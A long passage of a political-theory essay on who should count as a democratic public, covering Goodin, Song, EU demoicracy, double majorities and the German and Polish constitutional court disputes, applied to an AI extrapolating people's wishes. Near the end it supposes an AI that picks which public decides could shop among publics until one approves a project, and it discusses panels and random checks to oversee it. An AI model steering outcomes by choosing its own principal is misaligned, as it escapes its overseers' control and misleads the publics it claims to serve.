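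Terry Macdonald, in *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008), starts from power instead. She identifies who holds power over an issue, whether a state, a company or a charity, and builds a constituency from the people whose lives that power constrains. Suppose a clothing brand in Madrid sets delivery dates that force factory workers in Dhaka to work nights. The workers have no vote in Spain, and their own government doesn't set the dates. On Macdonald's approach, they are a constituency of the brand and should have representatives who can hold it to account on this issue.

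This narrows the public considerably. A shopper in Oslo whose coat arrives late has an interest in the delivery dates, but the brand does not control her life in any serious way. The approach also suits the problem Leo XIV described, in which companies make decisions for people who are not their citizens. It works less well for emissions, where the harm comes from billions of separate choices and nobody holds most of the power.

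### How large the public becomes

Goodin accepts that the all-affected principle leads to a global public because, as Song (2012) explains in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, a public cannot consist only of the people whom a decision actually affects. Suppose a county must build an incinerator beside one of two villages. If only one village votes, it sends the incinerator to the other and affects only the people who had no vote. If both vote, the incinerator still ends up beside just one of them. No list of voters matches the people whom its own decision affects, and even an AI that predicted every vote perfectly would not find one.

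Goodin therefore includes everyone the decision might affect. But the county could have considered a third village, or shipped its waste abroad, so the people in those places have a claim to be included too. Once the public includes everyone any possible proposal might affect, it is practically the whole world.

Dahl's objection is that each citizen has less influence in a larger unit, even though the unit can control more of what matters to them. In a passage that Song quotes, Dahl wrote that perhaps "not even a faint approximation to equal participation is possible" in an association of everyone affected. If each person speaks for ten minutes, an eight-hour meeting has time for 48 people. A town of 10,000 would need about 208 such meetings, and everyone alive would need more than 150,000 years of continuous speeches.

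Votes lose influence more slowly than speeches. If n other people voted by tossing coins, the chance that one more vote would decide the result is about

√(2/(πn))

which is 1 in 125 for the town and roughly 1 in 110,000 for the world. Real elections are rarely that close. Song cites studies that find the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta, with little difference among the rest, which suggests that merely halving a large public would not do much for participation.

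Extrapolation removes the first of these limits, because an AI that can model everyone alive can give each person the equivalent of far more than ten minutes. It can't remove the second, because a person in a base of eight billion has a smaller share of the result than a person in a base of 400, however carefully the AI models her wishes.

### Publics that keep changing

A different public for each decision would avoid the problem of size, but Song doubts that strangers who meet for one vote would have the solidarity democracy needs. In her account, democracy requires political equality, which means that members have equal rights and real opportunities to use them. Political equality depends on solidarity because people have to listen to each other and sometimes give way or pay for someone else's benefits. Representatives would also not know in advance whom they answered to, and much of the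 politics would be about who should have a say. She concludes that the territorial state should define the public, partly because it already enforces rights and has institutions in which people have learned to trust each other.

Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that these changing publics, which he calls "floating" demoi, make self-rule impossible. Two people who share a staircase might belong to different publics for noise, recycling and dogs. Either each rule would need its own inspectors, or one police force would have to apply a different set of rules to each resident. In both cases, the two would struggle to tell what they may expect of each other. Someone must also decide who belongs to each public, and whoever does so exercises political power that no public has authorised.

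Theuns rejects a global public too, because its government could not inform its citizens or explain and justify its decisions well enough for anyone to hold it to account. He prefers to start from existing states and include everyone permanently subject to their laws. Each reform then has to improve on what came before. In 1971, Swiss men voted to let women vote in federal elections, which made Switzerland more democratic even though no woman had a vote on the reform. This approach works well for the boundary problem inside a state, but it gives a farmer no vote on a neighbouring country's dam across his river, because he is not subject to that country's laws.

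### Standing bodies for particular issues

Defenders of functional publics can propose permanent ones instead of a new one for every vote. The countries along a river could create a permanent commission for dams, irrigation and fishing, with a published list of voters and a review of its boundary every ten years. The voters would know which questions the commission decides, and could remove its members if they decided badly. The replenishment district near Los Angeles has worked roughly like this since 1959, with a boundary that follows the groundwater instead of city or county lines. Its record is hard to reconcile with the claim that functional publics cannot govern themselves.

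Neighbours can live under different laws without the legal system collapsing. Lebanon's religious communities have their own laws on marriage and divorce, even when their members live in the same building. The arrangement has serious faults, but people generally know which law applies to them because membership rarely changes. Problems arise when partners belong to different communities, and many such couples fly to Cyprus for a civil wedding.

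The objection to floating publics therefore applies mainly to publics whose membership changes from one decision to the next. Standing bodies are more stable, but their members match the people affected less closely, since some decisions will affect non-members, as the flood at Tulare Lake did. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, offers ways to fix a poor match without adding voters. He separates who decides from where the decision applies and which issues the body may decide. If a city's plans would harm people outside it, the city can lose authority over those plans while keeping the same voters.

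Miller also denies that being affected by a decision always entitles someone to a vote. Job candidates have a great deal at stake and can demand fair consideration from the selection committee, but they don't get a seat on it. An AI could treat outsiders the same way, by extrapolating the wishes of a stable public and giving outsiders' interests a fixed weight. This seems adequate for a nearby town that would lose some trade, but it is much less adequate for people who would lose their homes, because the public's members or the AI's designers would set the weight.

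Goodin's chapter in Bowman's collection also replies to the case for territorial publics. He argues that nearness mattered only because people interacted mostly with those who lived near them. Trade and pollution now connect people who live far apart, so the reason for including neighbours applies to distant people too. His argument is persuasive about who has a stake, but it doesn't show that those people trust each other. Song also allows for part of his point. She would keep the state's public and use the all-affected principle to adjust it, for example by giving votes to residents who are not citizens.

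### Whether an extrapolated public has to last

An AI can model a public that never meets in person or votes, so several of these objections lose their force. People don't have to turn up, study the question or work out which of many changing publics they belong to, and the AI doesn't need representatives who might be unsure whom they serve. Brock (2011) argues that at the global level there is often good reason to judge a system by how well it protects people's interests, and that a system that protects them and is suitably accountable can claim to be democratic. An AI that served short-lived publics well would meet at least the first of these two requirements.

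Solidarity is harder to replace. Suppose that giving way on a decision costs one side 2 and benefits the other side 5. If the two sides will meet again with their positions reversed with probability p, and each returns the favour, then a side that cares only about itself gives way when

5p > 2

so p has to exceed 0.4. On a town council p may be close to 1, but in a public that exists for one dam it is close to zero. More information doesn't change this, because each side already understands the bargain. An AI serving many publics could keep the accounts itself, and give people who yielded on one question more influence over another. But it would then be combining the same people's wishes across many decisions, and so treating them as a lasting group.

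Extrapolation raises a similar difficulty. In Yudkowsky's definition, people's volitions are partly what they would want if they "had grown up farther together", and a decision-specific base makes it unclear with whom. If a herring fisher lives in a harbour town, the AI might model her growing up among fishers to decide on net sizes, and among her neighbours to decide on harbour fees. This may produce two versions of her with different values. She could then want one thing as a member of the fishing public and the opposite as a member of the town's, even if neither version has made a mistake.

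The designer could avoid this by modelling everyone growing up together once, and then counting only the members' wishes on each decision. Outsiders would regain some influence, because they would help shape the members' wishes. For example, the residents of a town with the right to set its own shop hours would have grown up alongside a hundred million people who want the shops shut on the day of rest, and might have come to agree with them. Whether they agreed because they had become wiser or because they were pressured would depend on how the AI models persuasion.

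Accountability is the clearest reason for having a lasting group, and the group has to consist of real people. Suppose an AI approves the dam after extrapolating the wishes of everyone it would affect, and ten years later the fish have gone and the farmers downstream say they never would have agreed. The AI could rerun its model of the farmers, but if the model was wrong the first time, it may well be wrong in the same way again. Someone outside the model has to be able to demand the reasoning, compare it with what happened and reverse the decision. A public that existed only for the original decision can't do that, but a river commission or a state could, even if the AI had consulted a quite different set of people about the dam.

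## The European Union as a union of several peoples

States are lasting publics whose citizens can demand reasons and change the government, but many decisions affect several states at once. The European Union (EU) responds by counting its residents both as individuals and as members of national peoples. Political theorists call such a union a demoicracy, from demoi, the plural of demos (a people).

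Kalypso Nicolaïdis, a scholar of international relations, developed the idea in the early 2000s, when the EU was drafting a constitution. Opponents of closer union argued that Europe could not be a democracy because Europeans were not one people. Many supporters accepted this and set out to make them one. Nicolaïdis agreed that there was no single European people, but denied that democracy needed one. *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (Nicolaïdis 2013) describes a union of peoples "who govern together but not as one". Each people opens its laws and institutions to the others while remaining distinct.

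### What counts as a people

Nicolaïdis uses "peoples" to mean both states, represented by their governments, and the individual citizens who live in them. Both need a say because a government's position may leave out what many of its citizens want. She allows that some peoples might not be national, and that some individuals belong to several peoples or to none.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, use a stricter unit, the "statespeople", meaning the citizens of an existing liberal democracy, who share a purpose and have the parties, media and institutions to govern themselves. To show why both citizens and statespeoples have standing, they adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Representatives of citizens and of peoples agree on rules for a union without knowing which citizen or people they represent. They would reject both a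 union run only by states, which would give citizens no voice of their own, and one that counted only individuals, which would ignore the peoples.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig admit that they assume the equality of peoples and don't try to prove it. Their argument may work for someone who already thinks peoples have standing, but someone who thinks only individuals have standing will find little reason in it to change their mind.

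Bellamy's *A European Association of Democratic States* gives individuals a smaller role. On this view, a people is a group that can govern itself fairly by majority vote. Its members need roughly equal stakes in their common decisions taken together, and enough sympathy for one another to accept losing some of them. Bellamy argues that Europeans meet these conditions within their states but not across the continent, so the states should jointly control the union on their peoples' behalf. He notes that fewer than 5% of the EU's population used the rights of EU citizenship, which mostly concerned moving and working abroad.

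### Unanimity, majorities and seats

EU rules give peoples more weight on some decisions than on others. Every member state must consent to a treaty change, each by its own procedure. Germany and Belgium ratify by parliamentary vote, while some others hold referendums. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig complain that governments often call these referendums for tactical reasons, and that voters then use them to judge the government.

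Most ordinary laws need a double majority in the Council. At least 55% of the member states, which means 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and they must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Any 13 states can therefore block a law, however small they are. A group with more than 35% of the population can also block one, but only if it includes at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the population but still need a fourth state. Ministers usually look for a consensus before they vote.

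The European Parliament, which must also approve most laws, represents individuals, but not equally. No country has fewer than six seats or more than 96, and larger countries have fewer seats per person. A German member represents about 870,000 people and a Maltese member about 94,000.

A state can also leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. Nicolaïdis thinks this matters because a people's consent to the union should never be final.

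The EU combines wishes differently for different types of decision, even where the public stays the same. An assignment rule for an AI could do this too, for example by requiring every people's consent for changes to the AI's basic instructions and a double majority for everything else.

### Three peoples in one union

Suppose a union has three peoples: A with 80 million members, B with 15 million and C with 5 million. For now, assume that the members of each people agree with each other. Three proposals come up:

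- Union courts would work only in A's language, which A wants.
- Every resident would pay €30 into a fund, which the three peoples would split equally. A would get back €12.50 per head, B about €67 and C €200, so B and C want it.
- The union would store all its nuclear waste in C, which A and B want.

| Proposal | Persons count equally | Peoples count equally | Both majorities required |
|---|---|---|---|
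| A's language in the courts | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| The shared fund | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| Nuclear waste in C | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A gets whatever it wants when individuals count equally, while B and C, with a fifth of the population, can live at A's expense when peoples count equally. Requiring both majorities stops both abuses, but it doesn't protect C when A and B agree. For that, C would need a veto or a right that no majority could override. A veto for every people would have blocked all three proposals, but it would also let a narrow majority in C, just over 2.5 million people, stop something that the other 97 million wanted.

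The outcome also depends on how many peoples it takes to block a law. If this union required at least two peoples to block a law on grounds of population, much as the EU requires four states, A could no longer stop the fund by itself. The results would be the same as when peoples count equally.

The table also assumes that the courts start out using all three languages. If they had always used only A's language, B and C would be proposing the change and A would block it. A double majority protects whatever arrangement came first, whether or not it was fair.

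The members of a people rarely all agree. If 60% of A, 20% of B and 40% of C want a new railway, 53 million individuals want it, but it fails under a double majority because only A has a majority in favour.

### The Swiss vote of November 2020

Something similar happened in Switzerland, where a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig mention this kind of double count as one way to give citizens and peoples equal rights over legislation. The Responsible Business Initiative would have made Swiss companies liable when they or their suppliers breached human rights or environmental standards abroad. On 29 November 2020, 1,299,173 people voted for it, or 50.7%, but it failed because it did not win a majority of the cantons (The Local, *World's strictest corporate responsibility plan fails in Swiss vote*, 2020).

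Six of the 26 cantons count as half a canton each, so there are 23 cantonal votes. *Switzerland responsible business initiative narrowly rejected despite gaining 50.7% of popular vote*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the initiative won 8.5 of these votes and needed 12. A milder law that parliament had prepared took its place. It included fines of up to 100,000 francs but no liability for what companies do abroad.

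Swiss Review, a magazine for Swiss citizens abroad, calls it extremely rare for an initiative to win the popular vote but lose among the cantons. The result started a debate about dropping the cantonal majority. But Constitutional Change's *Swiss votations on November 29, 2020* notes that dropping it would require a constitutional amendment, which itself needs a double majority of voters and cantons.

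The canton of Uri has about 37,000 residents and Zurich about 1.5 million, yet each has one cantonal vote. This equality is easier to defend when the question is how much power cantons should have, or whether a small one can keep its own language in its schools. It is harder to see why Uri, as a canton, had a special claim over the conduct of mining companies overseas. Zug, where several commodity traders have their headquarters, at least had tax revenue at stake, while the people living next to the mines weren't included in either count.

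### Doubts about the model

Ronzoni (2017), in *The European Union as a demoicracy*, doubts that demoicracy is a distinct third way between an association of states and a federation. She thinks the proposals tend to turn into one or the other. A union in which every people keeps a veto looks like an international organisation with unusually ambitious treaties, while one in which a majority can bind a people against its will looks like a federation with weak central powers. Schütze finds a similar split among the theorists, with Bellamy's version centred on national sovereignty and Cheneval's on popular sovereignty, and offers a federal model of his own.

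Ronzoni seems largely right about the individual rules, since unanimity and double majorities both existed long before the EU. Defenders can still claim that the combination is distinctive, because majorities make most laws but no people is permanently bound by them. For an AI's designers, the name matters less than knowing which decisions a people can block.

The second complaint is that small peoples get too much weight. Strict proportionality would give Malta about one of the Parliament's 720 seats, so only one Maltese party would be represented. Malta's six seats leave room for an opposition, which is a reasonable argument for a minimum number of representatives. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that models every resident, because the AI can take account of the Maltese opposition without giving anybody in Malta extra weight. Extra weight for small peoples would then need another justification,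 such as protecting them from being permanently outvoted.

Double majorities also make change hard, and EU laws face further hurdles, including objections from national parliaments. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, both want the Council to decide more questions by qualified majority. Social Europe's commentary *No Procedure Can Manufacture a European Demos* objects that, for defence or common spending, it is no longer enough for governments to consent on their peoples' behalf. Voting rules also do not prevent every kind of domination. In the euro crisis, creditor states set conditions for debtor states' budgets, largely outside the ordinary procedures for making EU law.

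Peoples without a state are the most serious problem, at least for anyone hoping to copy the model. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig compare the Estonians with the far more numerous Catalans. Estonia has a government in the Council, and Estonian is an official EU language. Catalan had no such status when they wrote, because no member state was Catalan. They regard this as mostly a matter for Spain, since a union that reopened every claim to nationhood would have to redraw its members' borders.

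An AI could look for groups that think of themselves as peoples instead of following existing borders. But if peoples count equally, groups have a reason to divide. If A split into eight peoples of ten million each, it would have eight votes out of ten and could put its language in the courts after all. In 1889 the US Congress admitted the Dakota Territory as two states, partly because Republicans wanted four senators from it instead of two. So someone would have to decide which divisions are genuine.

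### Extrapolating a people

To use a double count, the AI would also need to work out what a people wants. The simplest answer is that a people wants whatever its members' extrapolated wishes add up to, but this leaves open whose method should be used to add them up. The Swiss decide constitutional questions by a double majority of voters and cantons, so an AI that respected their method would have to extrapolate the wishes of 26 cantons as well.

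Alternatively, the AI could model a people's institutions by simulating another fifty years of argument in its parliament, newspapers and courts. This fits Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's view of what makes a group a people, but it also carries over the institutions' faults. A parliament that has ignored its rural voters for decades might continue to ignore them in the simulation.

A third approach gives a people interests of its own. Suppose each Estonian parent, on reflection, would rather have their own child taught in English, provided that everyone else's school stayed Estonian. If the AI followed these wishes one family at a time, the language would disappear from schools although nobody wanted that. The AI could prevent this without appealing to a separate national wish, by asking the parents about the whole school system. The approaches lead to different decisions only if the Estonians,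 fully informed, would be content to lose the language. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig say that people claim rights as groups because groups help to protect their freedom. On that reasoning, a people has no claim to survive if all of its members would reject that claim.

The case for counting peoples also depends on how people identify, which extrapolation might change. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig cite figures showing that fewer than 15% of EU residents saw themselves exclusively or mainly as European, while about 40% had an exclusively national identity. If the AI modelled all EU residents growing up together, it might produce the single European people that Nicolaïdis wants to avoid. If it modelled each people growing up separately, it would probably find strong national loyalties, partly because it had kept the peoples apart.

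Applying the model to the whole world raises further problems. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig limit their principles to liberal democracies, because a dictator's vote doesn't express his people's will. An AI could avoid this problem by extrapolating the people's wishes directly, but a people that has never been free to debate a question may have no shared view of it. Populations are also more unequal than in the EU. The 97 smallest members of the United Nations have under 5% of the population of all its members. They could outvote the other 96 if peoples counted equally, and could block any decision under a double majority.

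In 2013, Nicolaïdis was wary of exporting the idea. She thought the EU had grown out of unusual historical conditions, and that holding it up as a model for the world would recall the "standards of civilization" of Europe's imperial era. Nicolaidis (2024), in *The Third Democratic Transformation*, is more hopeful and treats the EU as a possible laboratory for democracy at every level up to the planetary. The option to leave would be hard to reproduce with an AI. A people that leaves the EU goes back to governing itself, but if a single AI were running everything, a people that left might have no government of its own to return to.

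### Peoples first or everyone at once

An AI that has extrapolated every individual's wishes can pool them all at once, or combine them within each people and then combine the peoples' answers. The two methods can give different results even when the peoples are the same size.

Suppose three peoples, X, Y and Z, have five million members each and are considering a proposal to stop changing the clocks twice a year. In X and in Y, two million people support it and three million oppose it. All five million people in Z support it. If the AI pools all fifteen million people and follows the majority, the proposal passes by nine million to six million and the clock changes end. If it first finds the majority within each people and then follows the majority of peoples, X and Y outvote Z and the clock changes continue.

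A coherence rule changes the results again. Suppose the AI acts only on a wish that at least three quarters of a group share. The pooled group is too divided, with only 60% in favour, so the AI leaves the clocks alone. If the AI instead assesses each people separately, X and Y are also too divided to have a wish, but Z is not. If it then counts only the peoples that have a wish, Z decides for all fifteen million people.

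Reducing each people to a single answer discards the wishes of the four million people in X and Y who agreed with Z. If the AI instead measured how strongly each person held their wish and added up the full totals for each people, the result would be the same as pooling. But the peoples would then be only a step in the arithmetic, with no standing of their own. A double majority avoids choosing an order by requiring both answers to agree. Here they disagree, so the clock changes continue.

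Combining wishes within each people first is hardest on minorities spread across several countries. The herring crews may be a tiny fraction of every country on the coast, so if each country settles its position before the countries meet, the crews could lose in all of them. Pooling everyone wouldn't help the crews much, because they would still be a tiny fraction of the total. For decisions about net sizes, they would need their own public, drawn from all the coastal countries.

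## The German constitutional court and the dispute over who decides the level

If the herring crews had a public of their own, it would eventually clash with a coastal state over a question both claimed, such as whether a wind farm may stand on a spawning ground. Someone would have to decide which of them had authority over it. Lawyers use the term "competence over competences", from the German *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, for the authority to decide which level has authority. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has insisted since 1993 that the EU doesn't have it. The EU's Court of Justice replies that it alone can interpret the limits of the EU's powers, which the German judges see as close to claiming that authority.

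### From Maastricht to Honeywell

EU law applies in Germany because the German parliament, the Bundestag, passed acts approving the treaties. When it approved the Maastricht Treaty, opponents complained to the constitutional court about a clause under which the Union would provide itself with the means to attain its aims. They read this as allowing the Union to enlarge its own powers, but the court read it as a statement of intent and let Germany ratify in 1993. The court warned, however, that European acts beyond the powers granted in the treaty (ultra vires acts) would not bind anyone in Germany, and that it would itself review whether acts exceeded those powers.

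The court derived this from the right to vote. Electing a Bundestag is worth little if it can hand decisions to a body that then takes more for itself. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court says that citizens should be subject only to public authority that they can "legitimate and influence".

In 2009 the court accepted the Lisbon Treaty too, but Germany had to delay ratification until the Bundestag had given itself a say over changes to the EU's powers that didn't need a new treaty. Some principles in the German constitution, including democracy, cannot be amended. On the court's reading, this means that even a unanimous Bundestag could not give the EU the power to decide what its own powers are ("competence over competences").

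In the Honeywell case of 2010, the constitutional court showed that it meant to use its power rarely. In 2005, the Court of Justice had set aside a German law that let employers hire people aged 52 or over on temporary contracts without giving a reason. The Court of Justice relied on an unwritten principle against age discrimination, which critics accused it of inventing. Honeywell had used the German law, lost a case against an employee, and argued that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers.

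The constitutional court rejected the complaint. It would declare a European act ultra vires only if the breach was manifest and shifted power away from the states in a structurally significant way, and only after giving the Court of Justice a chance to rule. It also allowed the Court of Justice a margin of error, so German judges would have to accept some rulings they thought were wrong.

### Two trillion euros of bonds

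The European Central Bank (ECB) runs monetary policy for the euro countries, while the states mainly run their own economic policy. In March 2015 the ECB started a programme to buy government bonds, hoping to raise inflation to just under 2%. By November 2019, the purchases had reached about €2.09 trillion, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). More than 1,700 people complained to the constitutional court that the ECB had strayed into economic policy.

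Following Honeywell, the German judges first put the question to the Court of Justice. In its Weiss judgment of December 2018, the Court of Justice looked at the programme's aim and instruments and classified it as monetary policy, because the aim was price stability and the treaties let the ECB buy bonds on the open market. It accepted that the purchases made borrowing cheaper for governments and improved banks' balance sheets, and that the ECB could have foreseen this, but it called these effects indirect. A central bank can hardly influence inflation without changing the cost of credit, which always affects public budgets.

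On 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow the judgment, calling its reasoning on this point "not comprehensible". Tribess (2020) notes in *The PSPP Decision* that the German court had never before declared acts of EU institutions ultra vires. The court listed the programme's effects on savers, tenants, homeowners and insurance customers, and on failing companies that survived because credit was cheap. If the stated aim settles whether a policy is monetary, a central bank can make economic policy by describing it as monetary. The Court of Justice had also looked only for manifest errors, and the German judges thought that such light review of a body with broad discretion would steadily erode the states' powers.

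The judges objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's harm at all. They did not hold that the programme did more harm than good. On a separate charge, that the ECB was illegally financing governments, they had serious doubts about the Court of Justice's reasoning but accepted its conclusion.

The two courts applied different rules for deciding which level should take the same decision. If the aim sets the level, whoever describes the aim has a good deal of control over the answer. But a central bank can't raise interest rates without affecting policy areas that belong to someone else, so a rule based on effects would always put it outside its own field. The German court compromised by letting the ECB keep the decision if it weighed the effects, which seems reasonable for a €2 trillion programme. It's harder to see why Weiss fell outside the margin of error the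 court had promised in Honeywell, since the reasoning in Weiss was debatable but hardly arbitrary.

The German judges ruled that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had to stop taking part in the programme within three months unless the ECB showed that it had balanced the programme's aims against its effects. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021), the ECB's governing council discussed the costs and benefits on 3–4 June 2020. The Bundesbank passed ECB documents, some of them classified, to the finance ministry, and members of the Bundestag could read them in its secret records office. On 2 July a large majority of the Bundestag declared itself satisfied.

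Some of the original complainants were not satisfied, but in April 2021 the court refused to order anything further because the government and the Bundestag had wide discretion over how to comply. Hilpold, in *So Long Solange*, sees this as a return to a more conciliatory tone. In June the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany over the 2020 ruling. It closed them in December, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to use every means it had to prevent a repeat. But a government can't promise how independent judges will rule, and the court never gave up its claim.

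### Why neither court can refute the other

The German judges hold that the EU has only the powers that its member states gave it. Germany gave its share through its parliament, which the German constitution forbids to let the EU create new powers for itself. In their view, an EU act that goes beyond the powers given therefore has no authority in Germany, even if the Court of Justice has approved it.

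The Court of Justice bases its position on the treaties, in which the member states agreed to a common body of law and a common court to interpret it. The extent of the EU's powers depends on what the treaties mean, so in its view it should decide that question. If national courts decided it instead, the same EU rule could be valid in France and void in Germany.

The German court and the Court of Justice can each answer the other's objection by assuming what the other disputes. If the German judges object that the Court of Justice has a limited mandate, the Court of Justice can agree but say that it decides where the limits are. If the Court of Justice objects that Germany accepted its jurisdiction by treaty, the German judges can agree but say that German law limits what Germany was able to accept. The German political scientist Martin Höpner (2020) similarly argues that the hierarchy of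 courts is clear within the EU's area of authority, but no longer makes sense when the dispute is about where that authority ends.

The German judges admitted that both positions are dangerous. If every state could readily declare EU acts invalid, EU law would stop being uniform, but if no state ever could, EU institutions could rewrite the treaties by interpreting them. The judges concluded that this tension is built into the Union and that the courts must manage it through cooperation.

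More knowledge would do little to resolve this dispute. Both sets of judges have read the same treaties but differ over what gives those treaties their force, so an AI that extrapolated their views could find that they still disagreed.

### The same claim in Poland

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal made a similar argument in 2021 for a different purpose. After the Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power in 2015, it changed how Poland appoints and disciplines judges. The Court of Justice held that Polish courts must be able to review whether judicial appointments were lawful, and in April 2020 it ordered Poland to suspend the work of a new disciplinary chamber. In July 2021 the tribunal ruled that the EU had no power to give such orders. In October, in case K 3/21, it ruled that parts of the treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were contrary to the Polish constitution.

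The German and Polish courts both claimed to be defending a national constitution against an EU that had gone too far, but the cases differ in who asked for the ruling and who benefited from it. In Germany, private citizens complained, and the court added a check on power by making an unelected central bank explain itself. In Poland, the prime minister asked for the October ruling, which removed a check by telling Polish judges not to examine appointments made under his own party's reforms.

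The tribunal's membership was also disputed. In October 2015 the outgoing parliament filled three seats on the tribunal, and in December the new parliament elected three other people to the same seats. The tribunal itself ruled the second election unconstitutional, but the people elected in December took the seats anyway. A critic could therefore reject K 3/21 under Polish law alone, without deciding whether EU law outranks the Polish constitution.

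The European Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice in case C-448/23 and won on every point. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) reports that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal does not count as an independent and impartial court. It also reports the broader holding that national courts cannot determine the limits of the EU's powers by themselves. A court with doubts may only refer the question to the Court of Justice. This applies equally to the German constitutional court, whose independence was not in question.

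The judgment persuaded few of its opponents. The tribunal replied that the ruling rested on a false premise, the primacy of European law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (2025). A former PiS prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation", as Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reports. Wahl's *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (2026) found the tribunal still largely unchanged in early 2026. By then PiS had lost power and the authorities were ignoring the tribunal's decisions, but a president close to PiS could veto any law to reform it.

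### Four ways to settle a dispute over scope

Giving a central court the last word at least produces an answer. The US Supreme Court has the last word in disputes between the states and the federal government. In 1942 it ruled against Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had sown 23 acres of wheat when his federal quota was 11.1. He meant to use much of the crop on his own farm, but the Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would affect the national wheat market, which Congress could regulate. The Court doesn't always favour the federal government, even though two federal bodies, the president and the Senate, choose its judges. The EU's Court of Justice doesn't always favour the centre either, and in 2000 it struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising as beyond the EU's powers.

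Even a small lean adds up if nothing ever comes back. Suppose a court wrongly moves a local question to the centre in 10% of challenges and never returns one. After ten rounds of challenges, the share of questions still decided locally is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Reversing mistakes matters at least as much as avoiding them, because the local share would settle at about 83% if each round also returned half of the questions that the court had wrongly moved.

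Under mutual restraint, no one settles which court has the final say. Between 1993 and 2020, the German and EU courts each claimed it but mostly avoided using it, and both had a reason to write judgments the other could accept. This arrangement favours whoever acts first. By the time the German judges ruled, the ECB had been buying bonds for five years and couldn't quickly sell them. It also favours large members, because the euro could survive a Maltese refusal to take part far more easily than a German one. And it depends on good faith, which had largely disappeared in the Polish case.

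A mixed tribunal draws judges from both sides. France has separate civil and administrative courts, and its Tribunal des conflits, which has equal numbers of judges from the top court of each, decides which should hear a case. In 1873 it considered a claim for Agnès Blanco, a five-year-old injured by a wagon from a state tobacco factory. The judges were evenly split, so the justice minister cast the deciding vote and sent the claim against the state to the administrative courts. A mixed tribunal tends to favour whoever chooses the tie-breaker, and in France the minister kept the deciding vote until 2015.

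In the 1990s the legal scholar Joseph Weiler proposed a constitutional council for Europe that would rule only on the limits of the Union's powers. The president of the Court of Justice would chair it, and the other members would come from the member states' constitutional courts. These national judges would be in the majority and might lean towards the states, although no state could block a decision alone. The German court could still say that Germany's consent to the council had limits, but it would find it more awkward to defy a body that included one of its own judges.

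Voters can also decide which level holds a power, and here too the result depends largely on whose majority is required. In Switzerland, a new federal power needs a constitutional amendment, which must win a majority of both voters and cantons. This requirement favours the existing division of powers. In March 2013, 54.3% of voters supported an article that would have given the federation more say over childcare, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. The rules for ordinary federal laws favour the federation instead. Swiss courts must apply those laws even if they exceed federal powers, and opponents who collect 50,000 signatures can only force a national vote decided by a simple majority.

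### If the AI decides whose question it is

Suppose an AI follows the idealised wishes of a town on some questions, of a fishery on others, and of a nation or everyone alive on the rest. A developer wants to extend the town's harbour over a spawning ground, and each of these publics has some claim to decide. In the simplest design, the AI itself chooses which public decides. It would do so quickly, and probably more consistently than a court.

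But an AI that chooses which public decides also chooses its own principal, the party whose wishes it is supposed to serve. Suppose five publics have a plausible claim to a question and each, independently, has a 30% chance of approving a plan. The chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

An AI with even a slight tendency to favour building could usually find a public that agreed, and could truthfully report that it had followed that public's wishes. Training that rewarded it for finishing projects might be enough to produce this tendency, even without a hidden motive.

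Programmers could fix the rules of assignment in advance, and the AI might apply them perfectly in clear cases, but disputes would arise where the rules give no single answer. The German judges feared that an ECB under light review could gradually widen its own powers, even though it started with only one field. Unlike a court, the AI would also carry out its own rulings.

### If a human panel decides

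A separate panel could rule on scope instead, perhaps with members from each of the publics and an outsider to break ties. This would resemble the French tribunal and keep the AI from choosing its own principal. The obvious difficulty is the number of disputes. If an AI made a million decisions a day and it was unclear which public should govern one in 10,000 of them, the panel would receive 100 disputes daily.

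The panel would have to rule on types of decision and leave the AI to sort cases into those types, which would give the AI back some of the power the panel was meant to take from it. The AI would also supply most of the evidence. Random checks of cases the AI had not referred would help. A second AI from different developers would also help, although the panel might struggle to tell which AI was right when the two disagreed.

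The panel might also have its own preferences about harbours. Like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, it could be allowed only to reject the AI's choice of public, not to name another. This still allows some steering, because a panel that keeps rejecting will eventually get the public it wants. Yudkowsky saw the same danger in programmers who try one procedure after another until one suits them, which he called gerrymandering. He would allow them about three tries. A similar limit would suit the panel, with the project put on hold if it rejected the third choice too.

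Whoever appoints the panel can still capture it, as PiS did with the Polish tribunal. One safeguard would be to give each public a seat that the others can't fill. The panel should also publish its rulings, so that people can see whether the rulings always suit the same side.

### If everyone decides who decides

The third design lets a global base allocate decisions and delegate as many as it likes. CEV already allows this, since Yudkowsky wants its first procedure mainly to find out what people would like to replace it with. The replacement could be a "legislative procedure, god, or constitution". A constitution could let the herring crews set net sizes and the town set library hours.

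Starting with everyone is not neutral, though. Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures might settle into different end points, each best by its own standard. Asked who should have the last word, a global base might well answer that it should, while a league of villages might conclude that each village should. They would then be in the same position as the EU court in Luxembourg and the German constitutional court in Karlsruhe, with no shared premise from which to settle the dispute.

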